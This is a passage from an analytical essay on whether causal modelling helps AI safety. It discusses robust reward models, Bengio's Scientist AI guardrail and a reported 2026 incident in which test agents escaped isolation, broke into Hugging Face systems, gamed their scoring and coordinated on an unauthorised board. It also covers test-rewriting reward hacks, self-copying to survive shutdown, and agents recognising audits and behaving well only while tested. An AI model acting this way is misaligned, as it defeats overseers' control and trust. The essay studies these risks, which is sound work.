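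Crome was tested on RewardBench, which measures the percentage of cases in which a reward model picks the better of two answers. The table gives this percentage for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds training pairs to reduce reliance on superficial features.

| Category | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Harder chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
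| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

Crome had the highest average score in all six combinations of base model and training method, but it scored below RRM on harder chat in three of them. In another test, each reward model picked the best of 32 answers from a language model. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Crome's pick 45% of the time and the ordinary reward model's pick 22% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

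The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. On a benchmark that rewords the inputs without changing their meaning, Crome did best on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its accuracy fell 19.8% from its RewardBench level, while RRM's fell 21.5%, so much of Crome's lead came from its higher accuracy on RewardBench.

Some of the gains may also come from the language model that wrote the new training pairs, which was Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, and Crome still averaged 85.2% against 82.5% for RRM. They take this as a sign that the gains come from the causal method. But Gemma-3-27B is three times the size of the reward model, so the reward model could have learned from Gemma's judgement.

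The theorem behind Crome assumes that improving an answer's real qualities doesn't change its spurious ones. The paper acknowledges that this assumption can fail, since making an answer clearer may also change its length. The pairs with unrelated questions are partly meant to address this, and reward models trained without any neutral pairs did worse.

Two methods from 2026 look for the relevant information inside a network. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to reconstruct the question from the answer, on the theory that a relevant answer carries information about the question while padding and flattery do not. Using the reconstruction error in training raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.22% to 86.83%. But a refusal of a dangerous request can look off-topic even when it is the right answer, so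 the team switches the signal off when the preferred answer's reconstruction error is too far above the rejected one's.

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a reward model's internal representation into a causal part, which determines the score, and a non-causal part. They train the non-causal part to contain no information about people's preferences, and report better results in mathematics and dialogue and less sensitivity to length and flattery. Unlike the penalties of Wang and colleagues, this method doesn't require developers to list the spurious features in advance. However, it treats whatever predicts the ratings as causal, so if raters consistently favour long answers, the training objective doesn't identify length as something to discard.

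### Is reward hacking precisely a causal failure?

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* makes the much stronger claim that reward hacking, hallucination and failure under distribution shift are "each precisely a manifestation of causal blindness", and that causal statistics has a remedy for each.

The paper's evidence on reward hacking is a simulation in which a hidden factor, user engagement, increases both the quality of an answer's content and its length. People's ratings depend only on content. The reward model takes the answer's length and a noisy measure of its content as inputs. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, so a system could raise its score by padding its answers. The paper's causal reward model gives length a weight of about zero.

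That is the right answer only because the simulation's designer decided length has no effect. If the variables are Gaussian, the same data could come from a world in which people like long answers and the measure of content is exact. The causal method removes whatever length predicts from both the content measure and the ratings, then scores answers on content. As described, it would give length no weight in that second world either, even though people there like long answers. The simulation therefore shows how to remove a feature we already know to be irrelevant.

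The paper recommends a different remedy for real systems, which the simulation doesn't test. It recommends using an instrumental variable, something that affects people's ratings only through the true quality of the answer. As an example, it suggests randomly assigning answers to templates that fix their format but not their content. But these templates can affect ratings only through format, so they can't serve as the instrument. They would still be useful for measuring how much raters care about format.

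Many cases of reward hacking fit the causal account. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that the most common form exploits superficial traits that correlate with high scores but have no causal connection to success. It also describes systems that satisfy an evaluator without doing the work. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that reward hacking often involves optimising an objective exactly as its designers specified it, and that some agents exploit bugs in their environment.

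Suppose a company rewards a programming agent when its code passes a set of tests, and the agent rewrites the tests so that any code passes. Rewriting the tests does cause the reward, so the agent has not mistaken a correlation for a cause. An agent with a poorer causal model might never have found this strategy.

A defender of causal modelling could reply that the designers made the mistake. Passing the tests is normally an effect of the working code the company wants, which makes it an anti-causal feature, and the link breaks when an agent edits the tests. This is fair, and a causal influence diagram would show the problem as a path from the agent's decision through the test file to the reward. But on this reading, almost any imperfect measure of success counts as a causal failure once someone games it. The solution here is to stop the agent from editing the tests, which requires no causal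 statistics.

### Is hallucination?

Hallucination, in which a language model confidently states something false, fits the claim less well. The paper cites evidence that hallucinations are disproportionately associated with spurious correlations, such as a link between a family name and some attribute. This supports a causal explanation for some of them. But a model may also invent an obscure person's birthday because the date rarely appeared in its training data. Recalling a birthday requires only association, the lowest level of Pearl's hierarchy, and a causal model of the world would not supply the missing date.

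The proposed explanation and remedy also concern different stages of training. The paper first attributes hallucination to the objective of predicting text, which a language model is trained on before anyone applies a reward model. It then describes hallucination as confounding in the reward signal and recommends a causal reward model. None of its four simulations involves hallucination, and it says that no causal model of language generation exists yet. A better reward model might well discourage confident guessing, but that would not show that every false statement results from a causal error.

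### When the diagram doesn't match the system

Any correction to an agent's incentives depends on the right diagram. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this but note that developers often know the relevant arrows, because they choose the agent's inputs and its reward. Developers can still easily miss one. Suppose the company with the redesigned recommender retrains its click predictor every month on recent data. The posts change opinions, opinions change clicks, and clicks change next month's predictor, which determines the reward. If the system's objective includes future months, it can again gain by shifting opinions.

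*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) has language-model agents draw the diagrams themselves. The agent maps its possible actions, its objectives and external factors, consults the diagram when it acts, and revises it as it learns more. People can then inspect the agent's account of its task. But an agent that overlooks a side effect when it acts may also leave it out of its diagram.

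A correct diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and it can't easily represent causal relations that change over time. The tests consider only optimal policies, whereas a real recommender might never learn that provocative posts increase its reward. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive and argues that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem.

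The utility node represents the reward that the developers specified, but training can produce a system that pursues something else. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* cites evidence from production systems that reward hacking learned in one environment can generalise to broader misalignment. For example, a recommender rewarded for predicted clicks might learn to seek strong emotional reactions because they usually accompanied high rewards in training. It would then have a reason to change users' opinions, although the diagram of its specified reward contains no path through them. We could draw a new diagram with emotional reactions as the utility, but we would first have to discover that the system is pursuing them.

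## Whether causal models address catastrophic failures

A recommender that learned to seek strong emotional reactions could only choose which posts people see. An agent that ran a company's computers with a similarly mistaken goal could do far more damage, and a good understanding of cause and effect would make it more dangerous. Whether causal modelling prevents catastrophes therefore depends on who has the causal model and what they use it for.

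### The routes to catastrophe

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways people could lose control of a capable agent. Its developers may give it a goal that can be interpreted in a way they didn't intend. It may learn a goal that fits the intended one in training and testing but differs from it in use (goal misgeneralisation). It may also seize control of whatever rewards it. With almost any goal, it could have reasons to avoid being switched off, to gain power and to deceive anyone who might interfere. People can also cause a catastrophe by using AI to do harm deliberately or by taking less care in order to keep up with competitors.

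The table sets these routes against the three promises of causal modelling.

| Route | Robustness | Counterfactual explanations | Causal audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent has the wrong goal | Can improve the reward it learns from, but also makes its plans more reliable | Explain single actions, not the goal behind them | Can find bad incentives before training and may find bad goals afterwards |
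| An agent deceives people | No protection | Untrustworthy if the agent writes them | Can test whether it acts differently when unobserved |
| People misuse a system | Makes the system more reliable for them too | No protection | Can measure what it would help them do |
| Companies cut corners | Reduces errors on unfamiliar data | Little protection | Protect only if someone acts on the results |

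Robustness helps most before an agent has formed its goal. If a reward model scores long answers higher because of a spurious correlation, removing the correlation gives the agent a better reward to learn from. Once the agent has a goal, robustness makes it better at pursuing that goal in new conditions, whatever the goal is.

Explanations have a different weakness. Suppose the agent managing a data centre copies itself to a second site, and we learn that it would not have done so if the first site had had a backup. This could be true whether the agent is protecting the service or wants to survive a shutdown. To find out which, we could run the agent in two simulated data centres that differ only in whether the copy would survive a shutdown. If it copies itself only where the copy would survive, we have reason to worry that it wants to avoid being shut down.

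This experiment is a causal audit, probably the most useful of the three tools against a wrong goal or deception. But the language models in the hiring audits recognised obvious tests, and an agent that recognised this one could behave well only during the test. Investigators could instead patch the network with activations from a run in which the agent believed nobody was watching, but they would need a good idea of where the network represents being watched.

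### Is causal confusion dangerous?

Some AI safety researchers give robustness a larger role. They worry about causal confusion, in which a system mistakes a correlation for a cause. Suppose a model learns from company records that projects with weekly status reports usually succeed. The reports have no effect, but good managers write more of them and run their projects well. Among projects with reports, 90% succeed under good managers and 30% under poor ones. If good managers ran 80% of the projects with reports in the records, the model will learn a success rate of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. In an office where good managers run only 20% of such projects, the actual rate is 42%.

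The researchers argue that more records of the same kind would not correct this mistake, because the right prediction depends on the manager, whom the records omit. Critics reply that a large network can often infer such a hidden factor from context. They add that its training data includes much text about management and about the difference between correlation and causation, so it may learn the true causes alongside the correlation. Proponents of causal models answer that a model can identify a likely hidden factor without being able to determine its value in a particular case. Both replies seem right, and which matters more depends on how much context the model gets.

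Less controversially, developers train a system to predict and then use it to act, and acting breaks correlations. For example, when the system writes the status report, we can no longer learn anything about the manager from the report.

Further training might solve the problem, because a confused system could learn from its early failures. Those who worry about confusion reply that more training on recorded examples may only replace one spurious correlation with another. They accept that a system learns better by acting and seeing the results, but they thought the most important open question was whether this would be enough. They made this argument when developers trained language models mostly on fixed collections of text. Developers now also train agents extensively by reinforcement learning, which weakens this premise without refuting it.

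The last premise is that the remaining confusion would be dangerous. Critics think it would instead make a system less capable. An agent that wants to seize power has to predict the effects of its actions, and one that confuses reports of success with success itself will mostly fail. Some people who worry about confusion largely accept this, and say that a superhuman system would almost by definition not be confused in this way. Their main claim was that larger models and more data might not produce such a system. The critics accept that even a superintelligent system could be wrong about something vital to us, such as which beings are conscious, but they consider this a minor risk compared with the others.

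The critics are right about how an agent carries out a plan, but causal confusion could still affect which goal it acquires. An agent that confuses reports of success with actual success during training might come to value the reports. It could later learn that the reports achieve nothing and still want to produce them, just as people can know why they crave sugar and go on craving it. A better causal model would not correct the goal at that point. To prevent this, developers have to apply causal methods to the reward and the training data while the goal is forming.

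A system that makes mistakes could also do great damage if people let it run something as important as a national electricity grid. Making the system more robust would reduce this risk, as would not giving it control of the grid.

### The case for causal research in alignment

Hobbhahn and Seiler made a more modest case in a forum post from the time of GPT-3. They argue that AI powerful enough to transform society will plausibly need causal models of the world, so safety research should include studying how systems acquire these models and what the models contain. They accept that a network could represent causal knowledge in its weights, without an explicit graph.

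One reason to expect causal models is efficiency. Describing every possible dependence among 20 yes-or-no variables takes more than a million numbers, but 124 are enough if the variables fall into four independent groups of five. The other reason is that choosing an action requires knowing which variables are causes and which are effects.

Both reasons concern capability, so they don't imply that a system with a causal model is safer. Causal models matter for safety because we could predict a system better if we knew which causal model it had. Hobbhahn and Seiler also ask whether a system must experiment on the world to learn causes. They would prefer one that learned from observation, because an AI system's experiments on the internet could go badly wrong. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem limits what a system could learn from observation, though less so if it learns from text.

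Hobbhahn and Seiler also worry about the opposite of causal confusion. People tend to see causes everywhere, as in simple stories about why a candidate lost an election. If a system learned this habit from human text, or researchers built it in, the system would reason like a political pundit rather than a scientist. They call their view a hunch and say that correlations are often sufficient.

Supporters of this research have since suggested about a dozen uses for it. Some already have results.

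| Suggested use | Results so far |
|---|---|
| Work out what a system could learn from its data | Theorems about what observations and experiments can settle |
| Recover an agent's world model | A procedure proved for idealised agents and tested on simulated ones |
| Infer its beliefs and intentions | Mainly proofs of how little its behaviour reveals |
| Make systems robust | Worst-case guarantees, with mostly disappointing results on real data |
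| Predict decisions in new conditions | Limits that rule out nothing if the agent's goal is unknown |
| Explain behaviour through a network's internals | Successes on single tasks, often with several rival explanations |
| Define harm, fairness and incentives | Precise definitions that depend on an assumed causal model |
| Detect when people lose control over their own decisions | Definitions of causation that match intuition in many test cases |
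| Foresee when a stand-in for the real goal will fail | Limits for a simple relationship between the two |
| Check an AI system's plans | Established methods for estimating a plan's effects, if their assumptions hold |
| Design better tests of AI systems | Controlled experiments such as name-swapping |

Most of these results help people describe or measure a system. None shows a causal method stopping a capable agent from pursuing a harmful goal.

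### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models under reduced safeguards when they escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

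An early account in Fortune (2026) said that the models were looking for answers that would let them pass a test and not trying to break anything. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of their findings that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheating. About 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board.

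The agents competently pursued the wrong goal, although the harm was far from catastrophic. They were trying to influence the score, which required understanding what determined it, and they do not seem to have mistaken a correlation for a cause. More accurate causal knowledge would probably have made them more effective.

The developers might have benefited more. A causal influence diagram of the test could have shown a path from the agents' actions through the scoring system to a high score, their apparent goal. But OpenAI believed its controls isolated the agents, so its engineers might well have left out the relevant arrows. A diagram would have helped only if it had led someone to ask what the agents could do if the isolation failed.

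According to the news site CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. It might also have missed or failed to act on another warning from an audit.

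In its technical report, OpenAI says it plans to tighten security, monitor the models' written reasoning, change how it trains and evaluates models, and respond better to incidents. It also says that the guardrails in its products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had a tool that could recognise the danger but was not using it where the incident occurred.

### Scientist AI

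As agents become more capable, a guardrail that is itself an AI system with its own goals may let a dangerous action through. Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 partly to address this problem. It would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions and give each answer a probability. People could use it for scientific research, as a guardrail for agents, and to help design more powerful AI safely.

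The 2025 paper makes its case without equations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal version of the part that makes predictions. Its target is the probability that statement $y$ is true given statement $x$ and a fixed dataset $D_n$:

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$$

The prior $P_0$ is a probability distribution over possible causal models before seeing any data. Each model is a computer program that provides an equation for every statement, and shorter programs could have a higher prior probability. A trained network $Q$ approximates $P_n$, which nobody could calculate exactly.

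A language model learns to imitate what people write, including text that expresses a wish to survive or to deceive. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid this by rewriting the training data. A measured temperature would be recorded as a fact, while a web page claiming the Earth is flat would be recorded as someone's claim, with its truth left as a hidden variable for the predictor to estimate. They expect the predictor to rely on hidden facts rather than imitation because one fact can explain many statements. For example, if a drug causes nausea, that fact accounts for complaints from many patients in many languages.

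A second network, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that bear on a question, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is. People can read these statements as they would the steps of a proof, so the variables have names from the start. Methods that learn causal variables from images cannot provide such names. But the proposal has to assume that the network uses each sentence with the same meaning we do.

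### Predicting consequences without preferring them

Accurate predictions can still influence what happens. Suppose a number goes up or down by one at each step, and people's reactions to the forecast make it come true whenever it gives an upward step a probability between 25% and 75%. A predictor could forecast a 75% chance of an upward step whenever the number is below 10 and a 25% chance whenever it is above. Every forecast would be accurate, and the number would drift to 10 and stay nearby.

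The proposal addresses this with consequence-invariance, which means that training must not reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. The predictor may still learn to forecast those effects by treating the release of its own answer as an intervention. It can then predict what would happen if it released a particular forecast, without training favouring one result over another.

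For the formal definition, let $\sigma$ be any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Write $\sigma Q$ for the predictor $Q$ with its answers rearranged in the same way, and $T(Q \to Q')$ for the probability that a step of training turns $Q$ into $Q'$. Training is consequence-invariant when

$$T(Q \to Q') = T(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q')$$

Swapping two futures that were equally likely beforehand does not change how training proceeds. In the example, we can swap up and down, so a predictor that is itself consequence-invariant must give an upward step from 5 the same probability as a downward step from −5. The steering predictor breaks this rule because it favours upward steps from both positions.

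A predictor that steered the number towards zero would pass, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues leave open. They prove that the ideal target $P_n$ is consequence-invariant, but they require the property only of the training process. A real, partly trained predictor will make asymmetric errors.

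### The guardrail and the safety bound

Because training may produce a flawed predictor, the design puts its answers behind a guardrail. The developers describe a harmful event $H$, and before each release the predictor estimates how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of $H$ in the current context $c$:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, do(\text{release})) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid c, do(\text{withhold}))$$

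Here $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The system withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the probability of harm is 0.1% if the system gives no answer. An answer that would raise it to 0.2% has a $\Delta$ of 0.69, so the system withholds it. One that would raise it to 0.15% has a $\Delta$ of 0.41, so the system releases it. But if ten answers each raised the log-odds by that much, the probability of harm would exceed 5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore also have to assume that the whole sequence of releases would be safe if the predictor were perfect.

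They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a limit that the developers choose. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any step $t$:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous at step } t) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

To derive the bound, the proof sorts predictors into bands with similar training error. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training starts. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof applies these two limits to each band and adds up the results. If one in a billion predictors is dangerous at the outset and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply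 the share by a billion, the bound would be 1, which is true of any probability.

The argument depends on whether the two quantities are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. They expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be small because a catastrophe requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, serious harm to 100 users would require the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical messages for each user. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

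Bengio and colleagues present this figure as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But the figure depends entirely on treating errors on different messages as independent. Suppose one predictor in a thousand has a blind spot for gradual manipulation. It would misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, so the share of dangerous predictors would be at least one in a thousand, however many messages there were. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that dangerous predictors could stop being rare if a predictor can vary widely in the directions that produce dangerous errors without much change in its training error.

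They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors. This is a good reason to think that training won't select for them directly, but something that lowers the training error could still happen to make a blind spot more common.

Readers who doubt both quantities can still rely on a weaker result. If the predictor approaches $P_n$ as computing power increases, and $P_n$ would be safe behind the guardrail, then the system becomes safe in the limit. This does not guarantee safety if the predictor's training stops early.

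### Objections and replies

A common objection is that any capable system will come to want to survive and gain resources, because these help with almost every goal, including accurate prediction. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor learns from a fixed dataset, so it could not improve its training score by influencing the world. If people later record the effects of its answers, they may use those records only in a new dataset for a new round of training. The reply is convincing as long as developers follow this rule. A company would break it by training ten predictors and keeping the one that worked out best for its customers, and competition gives companies a reason to do so.

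Others doubt that a system that never acts could compete with agents. Bengio and colleagues answer that ordinary software around the predictor can search databases, run code or choose experiments, following rules that people can check. They also argue that the rewritten data would not reduce predictive power compared with an ordinary language model, but they call this an engineering requirement that they have not tested. A company would also have to train the predictor from scratch rather than start from an existing language model. The theorem does not cover the safety of a full agent built around the predictor, although many people would want to use it that way.

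A more technical worry is that a network might contain information that its outputs don't show. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor has to reason through written statements whose probabilities must be consistent with one another. They argue that any hidden scheming in the network would either appear in those statements or cause mistakes that raise the training error. They concede that beliefs never put into words could remain hidden. Intervening on the network's internals might help reveal such beliefs, but these methods have so far explained only single tasks.

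Someone also has to define the harmful event. Bengio and colleagues write that a definition that could withstand pressure from an optimising system would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here, because the predictor does not optimise against it. This argument is weaker when the guardrail evaluates an agent that looks for loopholes, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

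The theorem also leaves out honest mistakes from too little data, deliberate misuse, inputs designed to trick the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact. A criminal could use a perfectly honest predictor to learn what would happen if someone sabotaged a water supply. The guardrail might withhold the answer, but only if the operator had left it switched on.

In this proposal, causal models let the predictor treat its own answers as interventions and let the guardrail estimate what an action would cause. The second use requires accurate causal knowledge, and it is the clearest case in which better causal modelling would help prevent a catastrophe. But the predictor is supposed to be safe because training gives it no stake in the outcome, and one could try to train a predictor that way without an explicit causal model.

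The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It cites Deleu and colleagues' 2022 method for learning probabilities over causal graphs as an early implementation, and it suggests several tests. Researchers could fine-tune an existing language model on rewritten data and see whether it became more honest and accurate, or check whether a predictor treats "this is true" differently from "someone said this" across paraphrases and translations. They could also train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, but Bengio and colleagues accept that finding none would not prove the claim.
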